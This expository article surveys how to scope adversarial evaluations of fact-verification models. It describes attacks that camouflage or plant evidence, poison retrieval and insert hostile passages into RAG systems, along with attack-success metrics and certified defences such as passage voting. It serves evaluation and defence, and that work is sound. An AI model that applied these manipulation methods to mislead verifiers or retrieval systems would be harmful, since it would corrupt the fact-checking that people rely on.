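# Scoping adversarial evaluations of fact-verification models

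## How fact-verification models use evidence and how it can be manipulated

A fact-verification model, or verifier, takes a claim and some evidence and returns a verdict on whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is insufficient to decide. The verdict depends on the evidence, which often comes from Wikipedia or the open web, where strangers can edit and publish text. Someone who wants a different verdict can therefore alter the evidence instead of the claim. An adversarial evaluation tests a verifier on a chosen set of these alterations and measures how often its verdicts are wrong. No evaluator can test every possible alteration, so the value of the result depends on which ones the evaluator chose and why.

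### From claim to verdict

Automated fact-checking usually runs in four stages, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025). The system first picks out a claim worth checking. A retriever then searches a collection of documents and ranks passages by how closely they match the claim. The verifier takes the claim and the highest-ranked passages and predicts a verdict. Some systems also produce a short justification of how the evidence leads to that verdict. Tests of evidence manipulation mostly start with the claim already given, which leaves two points where the system can fail. The retriever may not retrieve the relevant passage, or the verifier may receive it and still predict the wrong verdict. Because the retriever passes on only a fixed number of passages, often five or ten, a new text that ranks high enough can also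 displace a genuine one.

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset of 185,445 claims (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Annotators wrote claims based on sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, then altered many of the claims, for example by negating them or swapping one person for another. In a separate round, annotators labelled each claim Supported, Refuted or Not Enough Information, and recorded the sentences that justified either of the first two labels. The guidelines called for Not Enough Information when the evidence did not strictly rule a claim in or out. For example, a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because a person can hold two citizenships.

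The first FEVER system worked in three steps. It found Wikipedia pages that shared distinctive words with the claim, ranked the sentences on those pages in the same way, and passed the best ones to a classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another. It gave the right label for 50.91% of the test claims, but only 31.87% when it also had to return the right evidence for Supported and Refuted claims. More than a third of its correct labels therefore came without the correct evidence. A verifier can look robust to manipulated evidence simply because it makes little use of the evidence it retrieves.

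Later systems replaced the word matching with neural networks but kept the general design. For example, *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) studies a retriever that compares numerical representations of sentences, followed by a trained classifier.

Many language-model systems from 2024 onwards instead break the claim into parts and search repeatedly. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two of these, InFact and DEFAME. InFact writes sub-questions about the claim, searches for evidence on each and combines the answers, while DEFAME plans its searches as it goes, based on what it has already found. Given the claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial, such a system may ask who first published the story. The source is a satirical website, which shows that the claim is false, and a search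 on the claim alone might not reveal this. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a similar sequence, in which one model splits the claim, calls Google Search, and produces the justification and verdict together.

*DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains models to ask useful sub-questions, combines the partial answers into a single verdict. It labels a claim Supported only if the answers confirm every part of it, Refuted if an answer contradicts any part, and Not Enough Information otherwise. In theory, this makes a true claim easier to overturn than a false one, because contradicting one part is enough.

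Instead of splitting the claim, the winner of the 2025 AVeriTeC contest gave its language model long stretches of retrieved text, according to *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026). AVeriTeC is a dataset of real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had already examined, with web documents as evidence and a fourth label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. The contest allowed only open models and, according to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025), less than a minute per claim, so a system without these limits might do better.

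Retrieval is still the weak point, even without an attacker. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) reports that earlier language-model agents were 54.2% to 72.8% accurate when they found their own evidence and over 81.6% accurate when they received evidence selected by human annotators. The paper's system, which gives the agent written guidance from professional fact-checkers, reached 76.9% on AVeriTeC.

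### One claim with three sets of evidence

Evidence manipulation means changing the texts a verifier may read to alter its verdict, while leaving the claim the same. *Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022) divides the attacker's aims into two: camouflaging and planting. Camouflaging alters the relevant evidence so that the verifier no longer finds or uses it. Planting introduces or rewrites evidence so that it favours a wrong verdict. An invented example, using the true claim "The Carrow Point lighthouse opened in 1884", shows the difference.

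| State of the evidence | What the verifier reads | Verdict it might return |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | "The lighthouse at Carrow Point opened in 1884 after three years of work." | Supported |
| Camouflaged | "The lighthouse at Carrow Point opened after three years of work." | Not Enough Information |
| Planted rival | The intact sentence, and beside it: "Harbour records give 1897 as the year the Carrow Point lighthouse opened." | Refuted |

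The camouflaged sentence contains nothing false, but it omits the date, and the claim can't be verified without it. In the third row, the true sentence is still present, so a careful verifier could still answer Supported, or report a conflict if it has a label for that. Whether a verifier does so has to be tested.

Abdelnabi and Fritz tested both aims on a neural FEVER verifier that reads the top five sentences, and limited the attacker to editing or adding at most five sentences per claim. On intact evidence, the verifier was right on 89.0% of the Supported claims and 71.2% of the Refuted ones. When paraphrases left out the details that mattered to the claim, those figures fell to 51.0% and 54.3%, and 83.8% of the changed verdicts became Not Enough Information. To test planting, they left the original evidence in the collection and added rewritten sentences that agreed with the false claim.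 Accuracy on the Refuted claims fell to 38.4%, and only 1.8% of the changed verdicts became Not Enough Information.

Attackers can pursue both aims in several ways. Camouflaging can remove information, as above, but Abdelnabi and Fritz also hid it by replacing letters with lookalike characters. A human reader sees the same sentence, while the model receives symbols it does not recognise. Accuracy on the Supported claims fell to 39.6%. Planted texts can deny a claim outright or undermine it less directly. For a true claim that Amazon had asked the public to help fund sick leave for its contractors, Qazi and colleagues had a language model write five opposing sentences. One denied the claim, another conceded that some support existed but restricted it to corporate employees, and a third said that internal audits had found no record of such a campaign.

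The design of the verifier affects how well planted text works. He and colleagues added passages written around the whole claim, in a quantity equal to 8% of the genuine documents. These reversed the verdict of a simple retrieve-and-read system for 57.4% of the claims, against 42.4% for DEFAME and 45.3% for InFact. These two newer systems search for answers to narrower questions, which a passage about the whole claim tends not to answer. When He and colleagues instead wrote passages for the likely sub-questions, and used the system's own justifications to decide what to contradict, the figure for DEFAME rose to 63.6%.

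### Changing the evidence and changing the claim

An attacker can also reword the claim and leave the evidence unchanged, and most research has focused on this approach. In their survey, Liu and colleagues counted 38 published attacks on claims and 13 on evidence, along with a few that alter both together. According to *CFEVER* (2024), the 2019 follow-up contest to FEVER invited adversarial claims that would fool systems built on the original dataset. In one experiment that the survey covers, rewriting FEVER claims in conversational language cut the share of relevant documents that a retriever found from 90% to 72.2%.

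Rewording a claim and manipulating its evidence suit different attackers. Someone who writes a false post can reword it to get it past a checker. Someone who does not control the claim, perhaps because a politician made it on television, may still be able to tamper with the sources. The two attacks also need different tests. Rewording may change the claim's meaning, so the evaluator has to check whether the old label still applies. Manipulating the evidence leaves the claim unchanged, but the evaluator then has to check whether the altered evidence still justifies the label.

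Papers differ on how they separate evidence attacks from claim attacks. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu et al., 2026) defines evidence-level threats as attacks on what evidence is created, stored, retrieved, ranked or used before the verdict, and includes paraphrases of the claim that misdirect the search. Classifying attacks by what the attacker edits is simpler for scoping an evaluation. A paraphrased claim is then a claim attack, even if it works by disrupting retrieval.

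### What an adversarial evaluation measures

An adversarial evaluation needs claims with known correct labels, a verifier, an attack set (all the manipulations that the evaluation tests) and a score. A test on clean evidence needs everything except the attack set. It measures how often the verifier is right without manipulation, which is a surprisingly poor predictor of how often it is right under manipulation.

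*GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave each verifier three evidence documents for each of 638 claims, then replaced none, one, two or all three with manipulated ones, keeping the claim and its label fixed. One attack altered decisive details, such as names, dates and quantities, in genuine documents. Two of the verification methods were compared using the language model GPT-5.4. RAFTS, which builds arguments for and against a claim before judging it, scored 51.7% on clean evidence, and a single direct judgement scored 50.2%. With one of the three documents tampered with, RAFTS fell to 9.2% and the direct judgement to 38.7%. These scores exaggerate the gap because they count only exact matches among six labels, five for degrees of truth and one for uncertain cases. On a score that gives partial credit for near misses, RAFTS still did better on clean evidence and worse under attack,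 falling from 82.5 to 61.4 while the direct judgement fell from 77.2 to 69.8.

It also matters whether the evidence is manipulated during training or when the model checks a claim. Qazi and colleagues contaminated only their classifier's training evidence and left the test evidence clean. In the worst case, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, still fell from 0.28 to 0.15. This result shows the effect of poisoned training, but not how a soundly trained verifier would cope with a passage planted in the evidence it uses to check a claim, as in the lighthouse example.

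Two scores recur in this work. Accuracy under attack is the share of all claims on which the verifier is right once the evidence has changed. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong under attack:

attack success rate = (correct verdicts that become wrong) ÷ (verdicts that were correct before the attack)

Suppose a verifier gets 80 of 100 claims right on clean evidence. An attack then makes 20 of those 80 verdicts wrong, changing 12 to Not Enough Information and 8 to the opposite label. It also happens to correct 2 of the 20 verdicts that were initially wrong, perhaps by hiding a sentence that had caused the error. The verifier now gets 62 claims right, so its accuracy under attack is 62%. The attack success rate is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%.

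The same outcome gives different attack success rates under other papers' definitions. *TextDecepter* (2020), a paper on attacking text classifiers, defines the rate as accuracy before the attack minus accuracy after it, which here gives 18 percentage points. *GenFighter* (2024) divides successful attacks by attempted ones, which gives 20% if the evaluator attacked all 100 claims. He et al. count an attack as successful only if it reverses the verdict, from Supported to Refuted or the other way round, which gives 8 ÷ 80, or 10%. Their term for the share of claims where the verdict goes wrong in any way is system fail rate, which corresponds to the 25%.

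Camouflaging mostly produces Not Enough Information verdicts, so a score that counts only reversals would understate a very effective camouflaging attack. The two measures differed even for planting in the tests by He and colleagues. With planted texts equal to 1% of the genuine documents, their tailored attack reversed 42.4% of DEFAME's verdicts and made 55.8% wrong overall. Counting every wrong verdict can also mislead, because Not Enough Information is sometimes the correct answer when the evidence has lost its key fact. The score should therefore include only valid attacks, which obey the attacker's limits and leave the expected verdict correct.

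### An invented evaluation

The example from here on is a single invented evaluation with invented numbers. The verifier searches a collection of documents, reads the top 10 retrieved passages and returns Supported, Refuted or Not Enough Information. The evaluator has 200 claims, each with a correct label of Supported or Refuted. The evaluator leaves out claims whose correct label is Not Enough Information because they have no relevant evidence to camouflage, so half of the attacks could not be applied to them.

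The attack set consists of 20 combinations of attacker goal, access, method, knowledge and budget, where the budget is the most that the attacker may change. In one combination, the attacker might want to reverse the verdict, be able only to add new texts beside the existing ones, write them from the claim alone, know nothing about the retriever and be allowed a fixed number of texts per claim. Doubling that number would make a second combination. The options for each part of a combination come from a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

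Applying each of the 20 combinations to each of the 200 claims produces 4,000 manipulated items. The verifier and the wording of the claims stay the same throughout. Before manipulating the evidence, the evaluator runs the verifier on the 200 claims with the original evidence, to distinguish errors caused by the attacks from errors the verifier already made.

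## Why the possible manipulations cannot be listed, and what can still be proved

The invented evaluation gives each claim 20 altered sets of evidence, but an attacker has far more options, even under a strict budget. The number of options is easy to calculate for simple edits but impossible to calculate for realistic manipulations, because nobody can list in advance the texts an attacker might produce. A few verifier designs still allow a proof that covers every manipulation within a stated limit, including those no one has thought of yet.

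### Counting the simplest edits

Suppose an evidence sentence has 25 words, each word has 8 acceptable substitutes, and the attacker may change at most three words. There are 25 ways to choose one word, 300 ways to choose two and 2,300 ways to choose three. The number of versions, counting the original, is therefore:

1 + (25 × 8) + (300 × 8²) + (2,300 × 8³) = 1,197,001

Testing every version at one per second would take almost 14 days. Twenty manipulations would cover about one version in 60,000. If the attacker may change every word, each position has nine options (the original word and its eight substitutes), and the total rises to 9²⁵, or about 7 × 10²³. Testing them all at a billion versions per second would take about 23 million years.

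Most verifiers read several sentences, and each added sentence multiplies the number of possible versions. Five such sentences with at most three changes in each have about 2.5 × 10³⁰ combined versions. Longer texts have far more. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed each word up to eight substitutes, taken from the words closest to it in meaning. The median film review in their collection had 10³¹ possible versions, and the maximum was 10²⁷¹.

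Deleting text requires no substitutes, but the number of possible deletions is still large. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, tested two small language models on eight corrupted versions of the evidence for each claim, using four corruption rules at two levels of severity. One rule deletes randomly chosen sentences. There are 86,493,225 ways to delete 12 sentences from an article of 30, and a test like this samples one of them. Accuracy also depended heavily on the rule. On English claims whose correct label was Refuted, Llama 3.1 8B was 80.00% accurate with intact evidence. At the milder severity, its accuracy fell to 55.79% when Shah deleted sentences that closely matched the claim, and to 22.11% when Shah altered details in such sentences instead.

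An attacker who writes a new sentence has even more freedom. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-word sequences. Most are nonsense, but even if only one in 10⁷⁰ made sense, about 10²⁴ sentences would remain.

A small sample can estimate an average over a very large set, which is why pollsters can question a thousand people to learn the views of millions. An attacker, however, wants the most damaging version of the evidence and may need only one. If 10 of the 1,197,001 versions change the verdict, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 1% chance of including any of them. An attacker who searches step by step, keeping the edits that lower the verifier's confidence, could find one much sooner.

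### Why the set is open-ended

A large set can still have an exact boundary. A version of the 25-word sentence belongs to the set if it replaces at most three words, using only listed substitutes. An open-ended set has no such rule, so an evaluator can't work out what share of it a test has covered.

Realistic evidence manipulation is open-ended partly because attackers can invent sources as well as edit them. They can make up a report, an institute that published it and several websites that cite it. Even a small edit may fall outside any list of synonyms. Abdelnabi and Fritz mention a real Wikipedia edit that changed the description of a medical procedure from "controversial" to "well documented and studied". They also point to organised disinformation on the Croatian Wikipedia that lasted for almost a decade. A campaign that long can rewrite many related pages so that they support each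 other.

There is also no formal rule that separates plausible text from implausible text. Jia and colleagues met a small version of this problem when they considered a simple defence, having the model treat all similar words as the same word. When they linked each word in a 50,000-word vocabulary to similar words, those words to others similar to them, and so on, 19,122 words ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They also used a language model's estimates of how probable a text is to exclude odd substitutions. But probability is a poor guide to what readers will believe, since true reports of surprising events are improbable too.

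Better text generators let attackers do more. An earlier generator that Abdelnabi and Fritz used for comparison copied the claim in about 20% of cases, while their own method produced more varied and plausible sentences. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a study of tampered passages in question answering, used fixed rules such as swapping one name for another, and lists this among its limitations. The swaps sometimes left contradictions in the passage, which an attacker with a language model could avoid. For example, someone who changes the opening year of the Carrow Point lighthouse from 1884 to 1897 may overlook a later sentence about its fiftieth anniversary in 1934, which a good generator would also change.

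Attackers also react to defences. Once a verifier can detect lookalike characters, for instance, attackers have a reason to try other manipulations, so a list that was complete for one verifier may not be complete for the next.

Abdelnabi and Fritz acknowledge that their evaluation is not exhaustive, and write that an exhaustive one "might be intractable" and that the task can only grow as language generation improves. Camouflaging failed in their tests when the attacker could only add texts, but they note that a future attack might succeed by adding evidence that outranks the relevant passages.

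### Proofs about word substitution

An evaluator can cover a set of manipulations without listing them, just as mathematicians prove statements about infinitely many numbers without checking each one. The set can even be infinite, as long as it and the verifier have a structure that a proof can use. A certificate is a proof that no manipulation within a stated limit can change a given verdict.

Suppose a toy classifier gives every word a score, adds the scores and returns Supported if the total is above zero. For the 25-word sentence with unlimited substitutions, an evaluator can find the lowest score among the nine options at each position and add these 25 scores. If that total is above zero, the classifier returns Supported for all 7 × 10²³ versions. The proof needs only 225 word scores, because each word's score does not depend on the other words.

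Neural networks combine words in more complicated ways, so Jia and colleagues adapted a method from image classification called interval bound propagation. It works in four steps:

1. The model represents each word as a list of numbers. For each position in the text, the method finds the lowest and highest value of every number across the permitted words.
2. From these ranges it calculates the lowest and highest values that the first layer of the network could produce.
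3. It uses those ranges to calculate the ranges for the next layer, and continues to the end of the network.
4. If the correct label wins even in the worst case at the final layer, the model is provably right on every permitted version of the text.

The calculated ranges are often too wide because they include combinations of values that no permitted word has, and the excess can build up from layer to layer. A missing certificate therefore doesn't mean that a successful attack exists. Jia and colleagues therefore reported two figures for each model. The first, certified accuracy, is the share of texts on which the model is provably right for every permitted version, so true worst-case accuracy cannot be lower. The second is accuracy against a search algorithm that looks for substitutions that cause errors. This is an upper limit, because a better search might find more errors.

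For a film-review classifier with ordinary training, certified accuracy was 0.1% and accuracy under the search attack was 7.9%. Adding four randomly altered copies of each training text raised these to 0.3% and 35.2%, a wide gap that left the true figure very uncertain. When Jia and colleagues trained the model to keep the ranges narrow, the figures became 74.2% and 75.0%. Certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds to compute, while the search took over three hours. However, this training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81% and took two to four times as long as ordinary training.

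These results resolve the objection about size, but only for a set that Jia and colleagues had adjusted to suit the proof. They started from an existing attack that changed words one at a time. Each change could affect which further changes were possible, and repeated changes to the same word could gradually alter its meaning. They called this a "hard-to-define attack surface" and replaced it with a fixed list of substitutes for each word of the original text. A real attacker has no reason to keep to that list, and the certificates do not cover insertions, deletions or new documents.

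Their other task was closer to fact verification. The model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. In a verifier, the first sentence would be the evidence and the second the claim. Jia and colleagues let the attacker change only the second sentence, so the best model's certified accuracy of 72.7% applies to rewording the claim. A certificate against evidence manipulation would have to cover changes to the first sentence, which they describe as possible but did not test.

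*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), by other researchers, appeared in the same month and applied the same method to changes of characters as well as synonyms. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) obtained no usable result from interval bounds for BERT, a language model that many verifiers are built on, because the ranges widen exponentially with the number of layers. Its own method certified 76.45% of film reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews. It also reports that a competing method, SAFER, gained some robustness but reduced accuracy on unaltered text from 96% to 82%.

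The 2019 work on symbol substitutions used interval bounds to certify a model that reads characters, so *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) is too sweeping in saying that these bounds do not work for models that read characters or parts of words. The survey also reports that some newer certificates apply to any model. All of these methods give guarantees only against small changes to an existing text.

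### Proofs about retrieved passages

An attacker who can publish whole documents calls for a different limit. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from retrieved texts. It assumes a limit on the number of hostile passages among those retrieved but none on their content, so the set of possible attacks is infinite. A proof is still possible because the paper's defence, RobustRAG, shows the language model each passage separately, or in small groups, and then combines the answers by a rule that limits the influence of each one.

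For verdict labels, the rule can be a simple majority vote. The model judges each passage without seeing the others, so a hostile passage controls only one vote, even if it contains a false report or hidden instructions to the model. An attacker can choose from infinitely many texts, but the only possible effect is to set that vote to one of three labels.

Suppose a claim is true and 10 passages produce eight votes for Supported and two for Refuted. The table shows the worst case for each number of hostile passages.

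| Hostile passages | Votes if they replace Supported passages | Votes if they join the original 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 2 | 8 to 2 |
| 1 | 7 to 3 | 8 to 3 |
| 2 | 6 to 4 | 8 to 4 |
| 3 | 5 to 5 (tie) | 8 to 5 |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 8 to 6 |
| 5 | 3 to 7 | 8 to 7 |
| 6 | 2 to 8 | 8 to 8 (tie) |

Each replaced passage can cut the lead by two, because Supported loses a vote and Refuted gains one. The verdict therefore survives any 2 replacements, but 3 can produce a tie. If the verifier reads the new passages without dropping any of the original ones, each addition can cut the lead by only one, so the verdict survives any 5 additions, but 6 can produce a tie.

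The verifier in the invented evaluation reads only the top 10 passages, so each added passage pushes out the lowest-ranked original that remains. The effect depends on how those originals voted. If the three lowest-ranked all voted for Supported, three additions tie the vote, just as three replacements would. If the two Refuted votes came from the bottom of the ranking, the first two additions only replace passages that already favored the attacker, and the verdict survives four additions. To check whether a verdict survives k′ added passages, Xiang and colleagues account for this by setting aside the k′ lowest-ranked originals and counting the votes of the rest. The verdict is safe if its lead among them is larger than k′.

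The attacker's goal affects the certificate too. If the two dissenting votes had been for Not Enough Information, replacing three passages could still produce a tie between that label and Supported, but an attacker who specifically wanted the verdict Refuted would have only three votes for it, against five for Supported.

Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" do not match exactly. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each separate answer and keeps those that appear in enough answers. The language model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords alone. Suppose a keyword must appear in two answers and the attacker controls one passage. Any keyword that two clean answers share is kept, and any that appears only in the hostile answer is dropped. The attacker can therefore affect only keywords that appear in exactly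 one clean answer, by repeating them or leaving them out. The certification procedure tries every combination of these keywords and checks whether the final answer is always right. If there are too many combinations to try, it counts the question as uncertified.

Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of several datasets, using 10 passages from Google Search and assuming that one was hostile. On multiple-choice questions, which are the closest match to verdict labels, the language model Mistral-7B was 81.0% accurate on clean passages and had a certified accuracy of 71.0%. Llama 2 scored 78.0% and 69.0%. Because each test used only 100 questions, these figures have a sampling error of about plus or minus nine percentage points. Certified accuracy was much lower for short free-text answers, at 31.0% to 38.0% on the RealtimeQA dataset and 26.0% to 36.0% on Natural Questions.

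As with word substitution, the certified figure is a lower limit on worst-case accuracy, and the accuracy under an actual attack is an upper limit. The table compares the gap between these limits in the tests by Jia and colleagues and by Xiang and colleagues. For the two question-answering tests, it gives the results for Mistral-7B with keyword counting and uses the more damaging of the two attacks that Xiang and colleagues tried.

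| Test | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, ordinary training | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Film reviews, training on random substitutions | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| Film reviews, training for certificates | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| RealtimeQA, one hostile passage | 38.0% | 72.0% |
| Natural Questions, one hostile passage | 26.0% | 62.0% |

For Natural Questions, the true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 26% (the certified figure) to 62% (the attack result). Reporting only the attack result would make the system look safer than anyone has shown it to be, and reporting only the certified figure could make it look weaker than it is.

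RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long per question as a system that reads all the passages together. In the question-answering tests, it usually had little effect on accuracy with clean passages, apart from one drop of seven percentage points. Reading the passages in groups of three removed that drop but reduced certified accuracy, because one hostile passage can spoil the answer from its whole group. These tests used fairly weak models. Stronger models might judge single passages more accurately, which would allow more answers to be certified, but replacing three passages could still turn an 8 to 2 vote into a tie.

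More recent defences try to use less computation, but their guarantees are weaker. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) converts every subset of passages of a given size into a point in a numerical space and looks for the smallest region that contains more than half of the points. The guarantee holds only if more than half of the subsets contain no poisoned passages. Ten passages form 120 subsets of three. One poisoned passage leaves 84 of these clean, but two leave only 56, which is less than half. Even when the condition holds, the proof limits only how far the combined representation of the evidence can move, and a small movement could still change the answer.

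Tan and colleagues also report 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate on a dataset with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, but their proof does not guarantee these test results. They are also inconsistent about what the proof requires. They first state that it relies only on clean subsets being the majority, but later they also assume that clean and poisoned subsets are geometrically separable.

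*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to represent how each passage affects the reading of the question, then discards passages whose representations lie far from the majority. For 10 passages, this takes 11 runs of the second model and one call to the main one. The method provably removes every poisoned passage if fewer than half of the passages are poisoned, the clean ones resemble each other, and each poisoned one differs from every clean one by a minimum amount.

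Quan and colleagues do not claim that every false document meets the last condition. Their proof covers only hostile texts that the second model represents differently from clean ones, and nobody can check this for texts that do not exist yet. The set of attacks it covers is therefore as hard to define as plausible text. This is a serious limitation compared with the vote, where the proof holds for any text.

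### What the certificates leave out

The vote's guarantee holds whatever text an attacker writes, but only up to a certain number of hostile passages, so a certificate for two does not cover three. Xiang and colleagues expect the number of hostile passages to be small in web search, because few attackers could compromise most of the top-ranked sites. That is reasonable for popular subjects, but for an obscure claim about which almost nothing exists online, a few new pages might fill most of the top 10. If the retriever divides documents into passages, a single hostile document can also take several places.

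Wang and colleagues tested verifiers with several shares of manipulated evidence to measure how accuracy fell as the share rose. A voting certificate can cover only the lower shares. Even when three documents vote unanimously, the result survives one replacement, but two replacements can overturn it. RobustRAG's certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the 10 passages were hostile.

Vote certificates also start from the original search results. If an attacker camouflages one passage so that it drops out of the top 10, the vote can treat this as one replaced passage. But if the search never found the relevant evidence, there is no correct verdict to protect. *With Argus Eyes* (2026), which studies relevant documents that retrievers miss, similarly notes that methods for helping a language model weigh its evidence assume that the evidence reaches the model.

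*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) proposes defences for the retrieval stage and gives a condition that is sufficient to guarantee robustness. But none of the settings in one of its tables meets that condition. The defence might still work in those settings, since the condition isn't necessary for robustness, but the proof doesn't show that it does.

Judging passages separately fails when a verdict depends on several of them together. For the invented claim "The Carrow Point lighthouse is older than the town's pier", one passage dates the lighthouse to 1884 and another dates the pier to 1891. Neither is enough alone, so a verifier that judges each passage separately may return Not Enough Information by 10 votes to 0. That verdict is wrong, but it would survive the replacement of any four passages. Xiang and colleagues count a certificate towards certified accuracy only when the answer is also correct,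 so a stable but wrong verdict would not raise their certified accuracy. They tested only questions that a single passage can answer.

Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting harder questions into simpler parts and applying the defence to each part. Some verifiers already split claims this way, but the certificate for the whole claim is then only as strong as the one for its weakest part. Suppose a claim has two parts, with votes of 8 to 2 on one and 6 to 4 on the other. Replacing a single passage ties the second vote, so the whole verdict is no longer safe if the verifier returns Supported only when every part is confirmed.

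A majority vote also needs enough useful evidence, but many retrieved passages contain nothing about the claim. Xiang and colleagues therefore consider a robust answer achievable only when useful clean passages outnumber hostile ones. If only one of the 10 passages gives the year the lighthouse opened, no counting rule can recover that year once the passage is replaced.

Even without an attacker, most of the retrieved passages may be wrong. The story about Sean Connery's letter to Apple came from a satirical website. If nine retrieved pages repeat it and one identifies the source as satire, a majority vote accepts the false claim 9 to 1. The vote would prevent a few accurate passages from correcting this error, just as it prevents a few false ones from overturning a correct verdict. Professional fact-checkers give more weight to the page that traces the story to its source, but if one passage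 can outweigh nine others, an attacker only has to imitate that passage.

Other certificates cover attacks on training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes guarantees based on how many training examples an attacker would have to change to alter a model's output. These guarantees do not cover changes to the passages that a trained verifier retrieves.

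If the verifier in the invented evaluation reads its 10 passages as a single text, the voting proof does not apply and the evaluator must rely on tests. If it votes, the evaluator can calculate from the clean votes how many hostile passages each verdict survives. Planting fewer passages than that would only test whether the software counts votes correctly. The evaluator could then focus the attack set on claims with close votes, attackers who control more passages, retrieval failures, and claims that require combining several passages.

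## Setting the limits of the attacker

Before choosing attacks, an evaluator needs a threat model, which describes the kind of attacker the verifier should withstand. For evidence manipulation, it specifies what the attacker wants, whether they can change existing texts or only add new ones, how much they may change, what they know about the verifier, which models and data they have, where their texts enter the system, and how hard the changes must be to notice. Each of these choices needs a reason, because it excludes some attackers from the test.

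### Why the limits should come from real attackers

The argument for starting from real attackers comes from research on image recognition. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. In well over fifty papers, the attacker received a randomly chosen image and could alter it only slightly, usually so that people would not notice. Many of these papers called this a security problem, but Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing example of a real product or service whose attackers would have to obey such rules.

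Real attackers have easier options. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or add a wide border to get past software that recognises the footage, because the audience will put up with it. Gilmer and colleagues therefore ask researchers to give at least one convincing real example for any limits they study. They also want limits that give both sides a chance of winning. It is not worth testing a verifier against an attacker who can rewrite all of its input and will always win, or one who can change only a single comma and will almost never win.

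Abdelnabi and Fritz set out the aims, constraints, models and knowledge of an attacker targeting verifiers, then varied several of these one at a time, so their results show how much each decision matters. They attacked about 6,000 FEVER claims for each label. Their main target was KGAT, in which the language model BERT ranks the evidence sentences and a second network, also using BERT, weighs the top five against each other. They repeated the tests on three related verifiers, two of which used RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT. These are all older, fairly small models, and a current language model might lose much more or much less accuracy under the same attacks. The differences between kinds of attacker are more likely to hold for current models than the absolute figures, though that also needs testing.

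### What the attacker wants

Some attackers need a particular wrong verdict, while others are satisfied with any. A minister who wants a true report of a scandal to go unconfirmed needs only a verdict of Not Enough Information, but someone selling a useless treatment needs Supported. Abdelnabi and Fritz cite examples of both kinds of manipulation on Wikipedia, where people deleted political scandals and incriminating information, and an edit made a controversial medical procedure look well studied.

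When a verifier's operator doesn't know who might attack it, it is safer to count any wrong verdict as a success for the attacker, because this covers both the minister and the seller. Counting only reversals suits an operator who mainly fears endorsing false claims, but it leaves out the minister. Both definitions exclude an attacker who is satisfied with a misleading justification for a correct verdict.

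An attack's success also depends on the claim's correct label. In the tests by Abdelnabi and Fritz, planted text often got false claims accepted but rarely got true claims rejected. To try to get true claims rejected, they wrote false counterclaims by hand for 150 true claims, had a language model generate evidence for the counterclaims, and added it beside the genuine evidence. This lowered accuracy, but they describe the success as limited. For example, the verifier still returned Supported for the claim that Fox 2000 Pictures released the film *Soul Food*, even though three planted sentences named Columbia Pictures instead.

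Abdelnabi and Fritz suspect that the verifier looks for any sentence that agrees with the claim and gives little weight to sentences that contradict it. This would explain why planted evidence easily got false claims accepted but had less effect on true ones. An evaluator who tested only true claims would conclude that this verifier resists planted evidence, so the threat model should include attacks on both true and false claims.

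### Adding texts and replacing them

An attacker with add access can only put new texts beside the existing ones, while one with replace access can also change those already there. Abdelnabi and Fritz ran the same manipulations with each type of access, and the table gives the verifier's accuracy in each case.

| Manipulation | Supported claims, replace | Supported claims, add | Refuted claims, replace | Refuted claims, add |
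|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 89.0% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Character changes that readers cannot see | 39.7% | 88.3% | 50.3% | 70.6% |
| Substituted words | 50.7% | 88.8% | 59.8% | 70.3% |
| Paraphrase that omits key details | 51.0% | 88.8% | 54.3% | 71.0% |
| Rewriting to agree with the claim | not tested | not tested | 49.2% | 51.2% |

The first three manipulations are forms of camouflaging, and they had almost no effect with add access because the verifier could still find the original of each damaged sentence. Rewriting a sentence to agree with a false claim is planting, and it worked nearly as well when the original stayed in the collection.

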